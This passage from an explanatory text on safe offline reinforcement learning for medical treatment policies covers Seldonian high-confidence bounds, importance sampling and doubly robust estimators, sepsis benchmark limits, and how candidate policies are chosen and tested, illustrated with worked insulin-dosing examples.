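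The approximation can be very poor for rare harms. In the earlier example of a policy that causes a severe low on 2 per cent of days, 55 per cent of thirty-day records contain no severe lows. The average and standard deviation of those records are zero, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the rate of severe lows. A bound that should fail for 5 per cent of records therefore fails for at least 55 per cent. Hoeffding's bound for the same records is 22 per cent of days, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

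### Belief about the patient: the percentile criterion

Bayesian methods treat the record as fixed and the unknown environment as random. The user starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the record to get a posterior. The percentile criterion, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Delage and Mannor, looks for the policy π with the largest number y such that

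Pr(expected return of π ≥ y, given the data) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ = 0.05 means that, given this record and this prior, the probability that the policy's expected return is below y is at most 5 per cent. Most clinicians would probably find this easier to use than a statement about other records that might have been collected. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) adds that y itself is useful, since someone who finds it too low can collect more data or try another method.

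The drawback is that the result depends on the prior. Suppose a patient has had no severe lows in 30 days. With a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible, there is a 95 per cent probability that the patient's rate is below 9.2 per cent of days. With a prior as informative as 99 earlier days without a severe low, that bound drops to 2.3 per cent. If that prior came from other patients and this patient's true rate is 5 per cent, 21 per cent of thirty-day records will contain no severe low, and the 2.3 per cent bound will be too low for all of them. An exact bound of the Seldonian kind, which is 9.5 per cent for a record with no severe lows, is too low for at most 5 per cent of records, whatever the patient's rate.

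Thomas and colleagues' warning about choosing among many policies applies to beliefs based on separate confidence bounds. It applies less to a full posterior, which already gives the right probability for whichever policy the algorithm picks, as long as the prior and the model are right.

Computing the criterion is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is known. Researchers usually plan instead for the worst environment in a set of plausible ones, which can make the guarantee much lower than it needs to be, even in a tiny problem. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a single action leads to one of three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior gives the bad one an average probability of about 5 per cent. With δ = 0.2, the exact value of y is about 0.15, but a standard way of building the set guarantees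 only 0.025.

### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is separate from how confident the algorithm must be that a policy satisfies it. Four kinds of constraint are common. The examples below use invented constraints.

| Constraint | Condition | Medical example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than baseline | Harm under the new policy is no greater than under the current one | A new insulin policy does not increase the share of days with a low | The current policy may be poor |
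| Expected cost within a budget | Average cost is at most a fixed amount | Glucose is below 70 mg/dL for at most 15 minutes a day on average | Many good days can offset a terrible one |
| Limit on the worst outcomes | Average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes is at most a fixed amount | On the worst 5 per cent of days, glucose is below 54 mg/dL for at most 30 minutes on average | Few episodes bear on the estimate |
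| States never to be entered | The probability of entering them is zero, or below a small threshold | A sedation controller never lets blood oxygen fall below 85 per cent | Someone must know how the patient will respond |

Any of these can serve as g, but many methods give a different kind of guarantee. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps expected cost within a budget. Prinster and colleagues also control an expected loss, averaged over the records the safe policy might have produced.

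An average guarantee does not imply a high-probability one, or vice versa. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per cent, and a method produces policies with a risk of 0.1 per cent from 90 per cent of records and 9 per cent from the rest. Its average risk is 0.99 per cent, which meets the tolerance, but it exceeds the tolerance for one record in ten, so it would fail a Seldonian constraint with δ = 0.05. Another method might keep the risk at 1 per cent for 95 per cent of records and let it reach 50 per cent for the rest. That method would satisfy the Seldonian constraint, although its average risk would be about 3.5 per cent.

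Limiting the worst outcomes makes more sense for a named cost than for the return, because a named cost can measure deep lows separately from long highs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that restricts learning to policies whose probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within a threshold. The method assumes that the user already knows how actions lead to unsafe states, which an engineer may know about a machine but a clinician rarely knows about a patient.

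### Objections

An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns NSF satisfies every Seldonian constraint. Thomas and colleagues accept this but reply that a sensible f gives such an algorithm a low score, so designers should look for one that returns NSF less often. The reply is fair, but f is only a goal, and the guarantee does not ensure that a user will ever get a new policy, so how often an algorithm finds one has to be measured. Thomas and colleagues also concede that the framework may not suit problems where returning NSF is not an option, for instance because there is no existing policy to fall back on.

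A constraint defined relative to a baseline allows a new policy to be as unsafe as the baseline. In the insulin experiment, the simulated adult's glucose was at or below 70 mg/dL about 1 per cent of the time under the baseline policy, or 15 minutes a day. A policy with just as many lows would have satisfied the constraint. Thomas and colleagues accept that the algorithm may only have to improve on a poor starting point.

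The general framework also allows a fixed limit, as in the tumour example, but the insulin algorithm only allows comparison with the current policy. If the current policy already exceeds a fixed limit, returning NSF leaves the patient on that policy, and the definition still counts this as success.

The constraint covers only the harms that the user names. In the insulin experiment, the user had named only low blood sugar, and every policy that raised the expected return also increased the time spent with high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues respond that the algorithm did what the user specified, and that a user who cares about high blood sugar can add it to the constraints. When they constrained the time spent with high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. That was the correct answer given those candidates, but it suggests that a user who names every harm may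 end up with no new policy. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no remedy for harms the user never thought of.

Finally, an average over patients can hide serious harm to some of them. Suppose a new policy cuts the share of days with a low from 10 to 5 per cent for 900 patients but raises it from 10 to 40 per cent for another 100. The overall share falls to 8.5 per cent, so the constraint holds even though 100 people have four times as many days with a low. A hospital that can identify such a group in advance can set a separate constraint for it. Thomas and colleagues' guarantee for the individual patient avoids the problem because g is then an average over that patient's days alone. However, each patient has to supply enough data for the test.

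## Judging an untried policy from old data

Checking whether an untried policy meets such a constraint usually requires off-policy evaluation. The basic method is importance sampling, which weights each logged episode by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the policy that collected the data.

### Reweighting the record

Suppose a clinic varies one dose at random, giving 10 units on 80 per cent of days and 12 units on the rest. A proposed policy would give each dose on half the days. In a record of 100 days, the 80 days with 10 units have an average return of 0.6 and the 20 days with 12 units an average of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible day to 1 for the best. The new policy would give 10 units 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as often as the old one, and 12 units 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as often. If the clinic multiplies each day's return by the ratio for that day's dose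 and averages the results, it gets

(80 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 20 × 2.5 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.70

This is what the new policy should earn, since half its days would average 0.6 and half 0.8.

An episode with several decisions has a ratio for each, and its importance weight is their product:

w = product over all steps t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the new policy and b is the behaviour policy. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the body's responses to them. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The clinic therefore needs no model of the patient, but it does need the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. Software can log these probabilities, but if doctors chose the actions, someone has to estimate them.

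The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over all the records chance might have produced. To see why, write p_b(h) and p_π(h) for the probability of an episode h under the old and new policies, and R(h) for its return. The expected weighted return is

Σ p_b(h) × [p_π(h) / p_b(h)] × R(h) = Σ p_π(h) × R(h)

The right-hand side is the new policy's expected return. The sum on the left covers only episodes that the old policy can produce, so the two sides are equal only if the old policy could have taken every action the new one takes. Otherwise the missing episodes count as zero. Thomas and colleagues point out that when returns lie between 0 and 1, this can only make the estimate too low, so a lower bound remains valid.

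Estimating the frequency of a harm directly from old data is dangerous, because episodes that the old policy could never produce are missing from the data and so count as harmless. It is safer to estimate the frequency of episodes without the harm and find a lower bound on that frequency.

The scale of the return matters for a similar reason. In the insulin problem no return is above zero, so an episode with a weight near zero adds almost no penalty. If most weights in the record are near zero, a bad policy can look nearly perfect. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) reports that its importance sampling bounds were overconfident until returns were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

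The no-drug policy in the AI Clinician dispute scored well for a similar reason. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that any policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would score well, because the episodes of treated patients who died would get weights near zero.

### The cost of long episodes

Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old policy takes that action half the time. An episode has a weight of zero if the old policy took a different action at even one step. On average, only one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ten-step episodes matches the new policy at every step, and that episode has a weight of 1,024.

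If every matching episode has a return of 0.8, the estimate from a record of 1,000 episodes depends on how many matches the record contains. It is zero with no matches (38 per cent of records), 0.82 with one (37 per cent), and at least 1.64 with two or more, although no policy can achieve a return above 1. The estimates average 0.8, the correct value, across all such records, but the clinic has only one record.

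Medical episodes can be longer than this. If clinicians had a 50% chance of following the AI Clinician's advice in each of a patient's 14 or so blocks, independently of the other blocks, they would have followed it throughout for about one patient in 16,384, or about one in the whole training set.

The weights vary far less when the new policy is close to the old one. If the old policy chooses equally between two actions and the new one chooses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8. Over ten steps, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.69, compared with 32 in the example above.

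Designers can also shorten the product of ratios. If a clinic draws the calculator's settings at random each morning and keeps them all day, the day has one ratio instead of three. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) describes a step-wise version that multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect that reward. This helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode, but not when the only reward is survival after 90 days.

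### Three lower bounds

The weighted returns are independent and their expected value is the new policy's expected return, so in principle any method for bounding an average applies to them. In practice their range is a problem. The hill-climbing example from the first section, known as the mountain-car problem, had episodes of 20 steps. Thomas and colleagues put the largest possible weighted return at about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, while the largest they observed was about 316. They compared four inequalities that hold for any distribution:

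| Inequality | 95% lower bound | What the margin depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Largest possible weighted return |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 | Observed variance and largest possible weighted return |
| Anderson | 0.055 | Largest weighted return observed |
| Thomas and colleagues' truncated inequality | 0.154 | Observed variance and a cap c |

The truncated inequality replaces every weighted return above c with c. For n episodes, the bound is

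average of capped returns − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

where s is the standard deviation of the capped returns. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a valid lower bound for the capped returns is also valid for the original ones. The middle term, a penalty for the range, now grows with c instead of with the largest possible return. If c is too large, the penalty is too, and if c is too small, capping removes too much of the real return. The cap must not depend on the data that produce the bound, so the method uses a twentieth of the episodes to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

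The best cap in the mountain-car data was about 100, which gives a penalty of only 0.009 with 100,000 episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the same cap would give a penalty of about 0.9, nearly the full width of the 0-to-1 scale. Even with c = 1, the smallest value the method allows, the penalty for 30 episodes is 0.30. A patient who supplies one episode a day would need most of a year to reduce the penalty to 0.03.

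The second method is the t-test from the first section, applied to the uncapped weighted returns. It has no term for their range.

The third is the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new records by resampling the existing one. It draws n weighted returns from the record, allowing repeats, averages them, and does this 2,000 times. The simplest 95 per cent lower bound is the 5th percentile of the 2,000 averages. The BCa bootstrap ("bias-corrected and accelerated") adjusts the percentile for skewed data:

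p = Φ( z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The correction z₀ is the value for which Φ(z₀) equals the share of resampled averages below the original average. The acceleration a measures skew by leaving out one episode at a time:

a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 × [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2))

where yᵢ is the average without episode i, and ȳ is the mean of these averages. If z₀ and a are both zero, p is 5 per cent. If a few large returns raise a to 0.1, p rises to 7.9 per cent, which gives a higher lower bound.

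In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues tested all three methods on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They drew from 20 to 2,000 samples, computed a 95 per cent lower bound, and counted how often it exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials. The bound from the truncated inequality never exceeded it. The t-test's bound was too high in fewer than 5 per cent of trials when there were few samples, and its error rate approached 5 per cent as the number grew. The BCa bootstrap had an error rate of about 5 per cent at every sample size.

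The t-test is cautious here because of the skew. A sample with none of the rare large values has a low average, and a sample with several has a high average but also a large standard deviation, so the lower bound rarely exceeds the true value. An upper bound on a skewed quantity falls below the true value too often, which is why the t-test failed so badly in the earlier example of thirty-day records with no severe lows.

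The gamma distribution produces less extreme values than real weighted returns do. The largest of 2,000 samples from it is usually about five times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. In the ten-step example with 1,000 episodes, the t-test bound would exceed the true value of 0.8 for only 0.3 per cent of records, but it would be zero or negative, and therefore useless to the clinic, for 92 per cent of them.

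Jiang and Li find strict bounds usually too pessimistic in practice. Komorowski and colleagues used a bootstrap for the AI Clinician and defended it as accurate with less data and safe enough for healthcare. Hanna and colleagues also consider it acceptable for high-risk medical predictions, but point out that it has no guarantee for a finite number of episodes, so its error rate is only approximately δ and may exceed it. The bootstrap resamples only recorded episodes, so if the record happens to contain no disasters, the resampled records won't contain any either.

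All three bounds also assume that the policy was chosen without using the same episodes. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that nearly all published methods for such intervals assume a policy fixed in advance.

### Accepting bias to reduce variance

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

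estimate = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the ten-step example, a record with at least one match now gives an estimate of exactly 0.8. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns, which greatly reduces its variance.

The drawback is that the estimate is biased towards the old policy's return. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, whatever the new policy is. The bias shrinks as the number of episodes grows. If the new policy is worse than the old one, the bias makes it look better than it is, and a bootstrap bound based on the estimate can be too high. Hanna and colleagues regard this as harmless when the only question is whether the new policy beats the old one, since a bias towards the old policy's return should not raise the bound above that return. That argument does not cover a fixed limit, such as 15 minutes a day of low glucose.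 If the old policy meets the limit and the new one does not, the bias could hide the violation.

Another useful figure is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². It is 64 for the clinic's 100-day record, so the record is about as informative as 64 days of using the new policy. In the ten-step example, it equals the number of matching episodes, about one in every thousand recorded.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, proved a finite-sample lower bound for this estimator. The bound subtracts a margin for the spread of the weights from the estimate, then multiplies the result by a factor that is 1 when the old and new policies agree and shrinks as they diverge. The proof covers single decisions with known action probabilities and assumes exactly one action in each situation earns a reward.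 This assumption suits classification better than dosing, where two neighbouring doses may both work.

Model-based estimators fit a model of how states respond to actions, then simulate the new policy in it, without using weights. Every logged step helps fit the model, including steps from episodes where the policies later diverge, so the estimates vary much less. But Jiang and Li stress that the error from a wrong model is hard to determine from the data.

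Hanna and colleagues separate two causes of model error. The first is that the record has no data on some action in some state, so the designer must assume what would happen. More varied data can fix this. The second is that the true dynamics are too complex for the kind of model used, in which case more data will not help. A bootstrap does not reveal this second error because every resampled model has the same faulty form, so the interval narrows around the wrong value. In one of their tests, a deliberately unsuitable model gave lower bounds that settled well below the true return. This error was safe because it underestimated the return, but a different unsuitable model could have given bounds that settled above it.

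Doubly robust estimators use a model and then correct it with the data. For a single decision, the estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ × (r − R̂(s, a))

where V̂(s) is the model's prediction for the new policy, R̂(s, a) is its prediction for the action actually taken, r is the observed reward and ρ is the importance ratio. Suppose the clinic's model correctly predicts 0.6 for 10 units but predicts 0.9 for 12 units, when the true figure is 0.8. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.75. The correction is zero on average for the days with 10 units and 2.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.25 for the 20 days with 12, or −0.05 over all 100 days. The estimate is then 0.70, which is right although the model was wrong.

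Jiang and Li extended this to sequences by working backwards from the last step:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where Q̂ predicts the return from taking action aₜ and then following the new policy. They proved that the estimate is unbiased if the action probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data. A good model reduces the variance, because the ratios then multiply small prediction errors instead of whole returns. However, even a perfect model leaves the randomness in rewards and in the patient's responses, and the ratios still magnify it.

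The choice of estimator also affects which bounds apply. Hoeffding's inequality applies to doubly robust estimates, but the truncated inequality requires values of at least zero, and doubly robust values can be negative. In the example above, a day with 12 units and a return of 0 would have a doubly robust value of 0.75 + 2.5 × (0 − 0.9) = −1.5. People therefore tend to use approximate bounds instead.

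A policy that always gives one recommended treatment weakens the correction further, because once the clinician departs from the recommendation, the ratio is zero and only the model's prediction remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) reports a higher estimated value for its learned policy than for clinicians, but notes that the estimate often relied on the model alone and had no statistical guarantee.

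Hanna and colleagues compared bootstrap bounds from several estimators on the mountain-car problem and on a simulated agent crossing terrain with cliffs. With a suitable model, both the model-based and the weighted doubly robust bounds came close to the true return with less data than bounds from importance sampling alone. With an unsuitable model, the weighted doubly robust bound was worse than the weighted importance sampling bound until there was a lot of data.

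They recommend the doubly robust method when the quality of the model is unknown, and the truncated inequality when safety must be guaranteed and there is enough data. For a policy that always gives one treatment, or a record whose behaviour policy is unknown, they recommend the model-based method. Hospital studies often meet both conditions, so these studies have to rely on the model-based method, even though its guarantee depends more than the others' on an assumption nobody can check.

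Another approach avoids weights by assuming that the value function Q is smooth. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, consider every sufficiently smooth Q that fits the logged rewards and transitions to within sampling error. They use the lowest and highest expected returns among these functions as bounds on the new policy's return. The method doesn't need the action probabilities of the policy that collected the data, but its guarantee fails if the true Q is less smooth than the user assumed.

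### What a sepsis benchmark leaves open

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much a model-based estimate can depend on treatments that clinicians rarely gave. It examines ICU-Sepsis, a widely used model built from intensive-care records, in which a policy's value is the proportion of patients who survive. The model has 713 states and 25 treatments, but it estimates responses from data for only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations. For the rest, it averages the responses to the state's well-recorded treatments by default. An alternative in the same software assumes that any poorly recorded treatment kills the patient.

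Under the default, choosing treatments at random gives 78 per cent survival, about the same as the clinicians' policy. Under the pessimistic alternative, random treatment gives 1 per cent and the clinicians' policy 42 per cent. The pessimistic figures are lower bounds whatever the missing responses are, but the default figures are upper bounds only if rarely given treatments are no better than the usual ones.

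With that assumption, the intervals settled 46.3 per cent of the comparisons that involved a poorly recorded treatment, but without it they settled only 6.6 per cent. Alif and colleagues examined 19 policies in detail and could not show that any of them beat random treatment without the assumption. The intervals account only for uncertainty about the missing responses. When the researchers repeated the exercise on simulators and estimated the recorded responses from limited data, about one in ten of the supposedly settled comparisons was wrong.

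### Bounds on the worst days

A user who cares about the worst days may want to bound the whole distribution of returns. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at most x by averaging the weights of such episodes:

F̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × [1 if Rᵢ ≤ x, otherwise 0]

One method computes upper and lower bounds on the cumulative probability at several values of x, dividing δ among them. Because a cumulative probability never falls as x rises, these bounds also limit it between those values, forming a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst curve that fits inside the band gives a lower bound on the mean, the median or the conditional value at risk (the average over the worst episodes). All these lower bounds hold at once if the band contains the true curve.

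Bounds on the tail need the most data. Suppose the lowest point at which the user computes a bound is a return of 0.3. If the data cannot rule out that 5 per cent of days fall at or below 0.3, the band allows all those days to have the worst possible return, so the lower bound on the average of the worst 5 per cent is no higher than that. Even for a policy already in use, ruling this out at 95 per cent confidence takes 59 days of data, all with returns above 0.3.

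Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, among other problems. Their curves are based on about 95,000 episodes, far more than one patient could supply. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter but had no guarantee.

Doubly robust versions exist too. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives finite-sample bounds for single decisions. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the estimator to sequences of decisions, where it remains unbiased and can have lower variance.

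Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, use such bounds to choose a policy as well as to judge one. Their algorithm picks the policy with the best lower bound on a risk measure such as the conditional value at risk. It handles single decisions with known action probabilities, and it still works when the old policy would never have taken some of the new policy's actions. For one fixed policy, the largest error in the estimated curve is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

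(σ + 1) × √(8 ln(8/δ) / n) + r

where σ grows as the new policy's actions become rarer in the record. The last term, r, is the share of cases in which the old policy would never have taken the new policy's action.

Wan and colleagues conclude that learning with a risk measure needs no more data than maximising the average, in the sense that the error shrinks at the same rate as the number of decisions grows. But the constants are very different. For the average over the worst 5 per cent, the guarantee multiplies the error in the curve by 20 times the range of the outcome. With 10,000 decisions, each made by a coin toss between two treatments, the sharper of their two bounds limits the error in the curve to 0.15 at δ = 0.05, so the guarantee only limits the final error to three times the whole range. Reducing that limit to a tenth of the range would take about 9.5 million decisions. Real errors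 are probably much smaller, but this can't be inferred from the guarantee.

More data cannot reduce r, and if r is 5 per cent, its contribution alone equals the full range, because the 5 per cent of patients who would receive an untried treatment could be the 5 per cent with the worst outcomes.

### Estimators in medical studies

Researchers can't check an estimator's accuracy on hospital records, because they don't know the new policy's true return. They therefore compare estimators in simulators and on problems where they can compute that return. These comparisons all show that model-based estimators give narrower intervals, but that the intervals miss the true return too often when the new policy differs greatly from the one that generated the data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much shorter intervals than other bootstraps,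 especially in small samples, with the same risk when the policies are very different.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested one-step decisions about who should receive a limited resource. Model-based intervals contained the true value 89 per cent of the time, less often than intended. Self-normalised intervals contained it more often than intended but were wider, with a median width of 20 per cent of the true value, compared with 12 per cent for the model-based intervals. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) describes a refinement of weighted importance sampling that often gave better estimates than the ordinary method, but its intervals contained the true value less often.

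Medical studies usually modify the weights to keep them manageable. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* gives the sedative's recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other doses, so that a single recorded dose that differs from the recommendation does not reduce a weight to zero. Strictly, the estimate is then for this softened policy, not for one that always gives the recommended dose. The study also reports the effective sample size, which shows how little data an estimate may be based on.

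*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) sets a floor of about 0.0001 on the clinicians' estimated action probabilities. One decision could still multiply a weight by nearly 10,000, so the study clips the weights and repeats the calculation without clipping as a check. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, on low blood pressure during surgery, compresses the weights with a logarithm and a further transformation. Clipping and compression make the estimates steadier but biased, so bounds that require unbiased estimates do not apply.

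Researchers also commonly report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four: simulation in a model, a fitted Q-function, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doubly robust estimate combines the fitted Q-function with importance weights, and all four use the same record of the patients' conditions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to treat agreement as a diagnostic and not as a reason to ignore shared assumptions.

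Studies still vary widely in their choice of method, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, calls for a standard benchmark. The findings on ICU-Sepsis suggest that such a benchmark should report an interval for each policy, because a single score can depend mostly on what the benchmark's designers assumed about treatments that patients rarely received.

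## Choosing a candidate and testing it

A lower confidence bound on an untried policy is valid only if the episodes used to compute it were not also used to choose the policy. An algorithm breaks this condition if it uses the same episodes to find a better policy and to show that the policy is safe. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* by splitting the data in two, with one part for choosing the policy and the other for testing it. Later Seldonian algorithms generally do the same.

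### One search and one test

The user sets δ and a floor for the expected return, which in the experiments was an estimate of what the current policy earns. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It sets aside a fifth of the episodes for the search and keeps the rest for the test.
2. For each policy it considers, it uses the search episodes to estimate the expected return, by weighted importance sampling, and to predict the lower bound that the test would give.
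3. Among the policies it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.
4. It computes the lower bound for that one policy from the test episodes. If the bound reaches the floor, it returns the policy, and otherwise it returns NSF.

Suppose a candidate's estimated gain over the floor is 0.03 in the test episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the record has 400 episodes, the test uses 320 of them. The t-test margin is 1.65 × 0.4/√320 = 0.037, so the lower bound on the gain is −0.007 and the algorithm returns NSF. If the record has 2,000 episodes, which a single patient would need five and a half years to produce, the test uses 1,600. The margin shrinks to 0.0165, the lower bound rises to 0.0135, and the algorithm returns the policy.

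The test result also depends on chance. A policy with a true gain of 0.03 passes about 38 per cent of the time when the test uses 320 episodes, and about 91 per cent of the time when it uses 1,600. With few test episodes, NSF is therefore only weak evidence that the candidate is bad.

### Testing several policies on the same data

Testing several policies on the same data can raise the risk of returning an unsafe one to δ times the number of policies tested. The 2015 algorithm avoids this by testing only one candidate, on episodes not used in the search, so the risk stays at δ no matter how many policies it searches.

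The other solution is to divide δ among a short list of policies. If a clinic tests five policies at δ/5 = 0.01 each, the probability that any unsafe one passes is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, even if the tests share all their data. The clinic may then choose freely among the policies that pass. However, each test needs a wider margin. With normally distributed averages, the factor in the margin rises from 1.645 to 2.33, so confirming the same gain takes twice as many test episodes. With 27 policies, it takes about three times as many. Setting aside a fifth of the record to choose a candidate requires less data, since the clinic needs only a quarter more episodes in total to keep the test the same size, but the result then depends on a single candidate chosen from a small part of the data.

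Many recent methods combine the two solutions by using one part of the data to draw up a short list and another part to test it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on clinical actions, gives each policy one accuracy test, plus a test for harmful actions in each of several patient groups. Five policies and three groups make 20 tests, so each test gets a twentieth of the permitted risk. The list must be final before anyone looks at the test results. A clinic that responds to NSF by trying another policy on the same test episodes breaks this rule and would need a new proof.

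A clinic could instead collect new test episodes after fixing its list of candidates. It could do this by continuing its current treatment, as long as that treatment varies enough to be informative about the candidates. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) takes this approach in applying the 2015 method to teams of AI agents, drawing its test episodes from the current policy once the candidates are fixed.

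Dividing δ equally is also slightly wasteful. Holm's method first tests the policy with the strongest evidence at δ/k, where k is the number of policies. If that one passes, it tests the next at δ/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. The total risk is still at most δ, but more policies can pass, which is useful if the user's favourite isn't the one with the strongest evidence. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses this kind of test to choose among language-model policies by the 10th percentile of their scores. The policy with the highest average, 82.4, had a 10th percentile of 49.6. The one the method chose had an average of 78.6 and a 10th percentile of 65.1.

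Testing a short list of candidates doesn't always help much. *CSPI-MT* (2024) studies policies that treat everyone above some cutoff. Its simpler method, without multiple testing, improved on existing methods in every experiment. Testing several cutoffs helped further only where the choice of cutoff needed to be more robust.

### A search that anticipates the test

If the search picked the policy with the highest estimated return, it would often propose policies that are unlikely to pass the test. Suppose the record has 2,000 episodes and the search compares two policies. Policy A has an estimated gain of 0.05 but a standard deviation of 1.5, because it often chooses doses that are rare in the record. Policy B has the gain of 0.03 and standard deviation of 0.4 from the earlier example. With 1,600 test episodes, the predicted lower bound is −0.012 for A and 0.0135 for B. A search based only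 on estimated return would propose A and probably end in NSF, whereas the 2015 algorithm proposes B.

To make the prediction, the algorithm takes the average and spread from the search episodes but computes the margin using the number of test episodes. If it used the number of search episodes, 400, it would get a bound of −0.003 for B and wrongly predict that B would fail.

The predictions are still too optimistic, because the search favours policies that did well by chance in the search episodes. With little data, it often finds a policy that looks certain to pass the test but fails. This overfitting does not make the algorithm less safe, since the test uses other episodes, but it wastes the test on a poor candidate when a more modest one might have passed.

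### Mixing the candidate with the current policy

Thomas and colleagues reduce overfitting by keeping the candidate close to the current policy. In each state, the mixed policy chooses an action with probability

α × (candidate's probability) + (1 − α) × (current policy's probability)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the current policy gives some dose 40 per cent of the time and α is 0.5, the mixed policy gives it between 20 and 70 per cent of the time, whatever the candidate is. A small α leaves the search little room to overfit but also little room to improve.

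The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search episodes into up to 20 parts, searches on all but one, checks the result on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. It then uses the α with the best average result.

Mixing also makes long episodes much easier to evaluate. In the earlier ten-step example, mixing a candidate that always takes the same action with α = 0.2 gives a policy that takes that action 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. This reduces the standard deviation of the importance weights 46-fold, but reduces the gain in return only fivefold if each step contributes to the return independently of the others. Episodes with a single decision don't benefit in this way, because the standard deviation and the gain both shrink fivefold.

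### Results on three test problems

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm with δ = 0.05 on a four-by-four grid, the mountain-car problem and a model of online advertising based on a large company's data. They compared bounds from the truncated inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap.

In the mountain-car problem, the truncated inequality never led to a new policy with 50 episodes. It did with 900 episodes, or with 400 if the algorithm also used mixing. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The t-test needed less data than the truncated inequality, and the bootstrap needed the least.

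They also ran a version that updates the policy repeatedly as new episodes arrive. On the grid, in mountain car and in advertising, the bootstrap could support an improvement after as few as 50 episodes, and mixing gave an early advantage. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases in mountain car and never in the other two problems. The advertising result is weak evidence about the error rate because it comes from only ten trials. Even if each trial had a 5 per cent risk of an error, all ten would be error-free 60 per cent of the time.

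A patient would need more than a year to supply 400 episodes. Real treatments may also need more data than mountain car did, because mountain car's starting policy left a lot of room for improvement, and a large gain is easier to confirm than a small one.

### Updating a policy repeatedly

The repeated version, called Daedalus, keeps a list of accepted policies that starts with only the current one. It runs the listed policy with the highest estimated return, adds a fifth of the new episodes to the search data and the rest to the test data, and runs the algorithm again. After accepting a policy, it discards the test data and starts collecting new test data.

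Updating the policy repeatedly during data collection can produce higher returns than updating it once, probably because each better policy generates episodes that are more informative about even better ones. With 200 mountain-car episodes and either the t-test or the bootstrap, a single run of the algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated updating reached 0.7 to 0.86.

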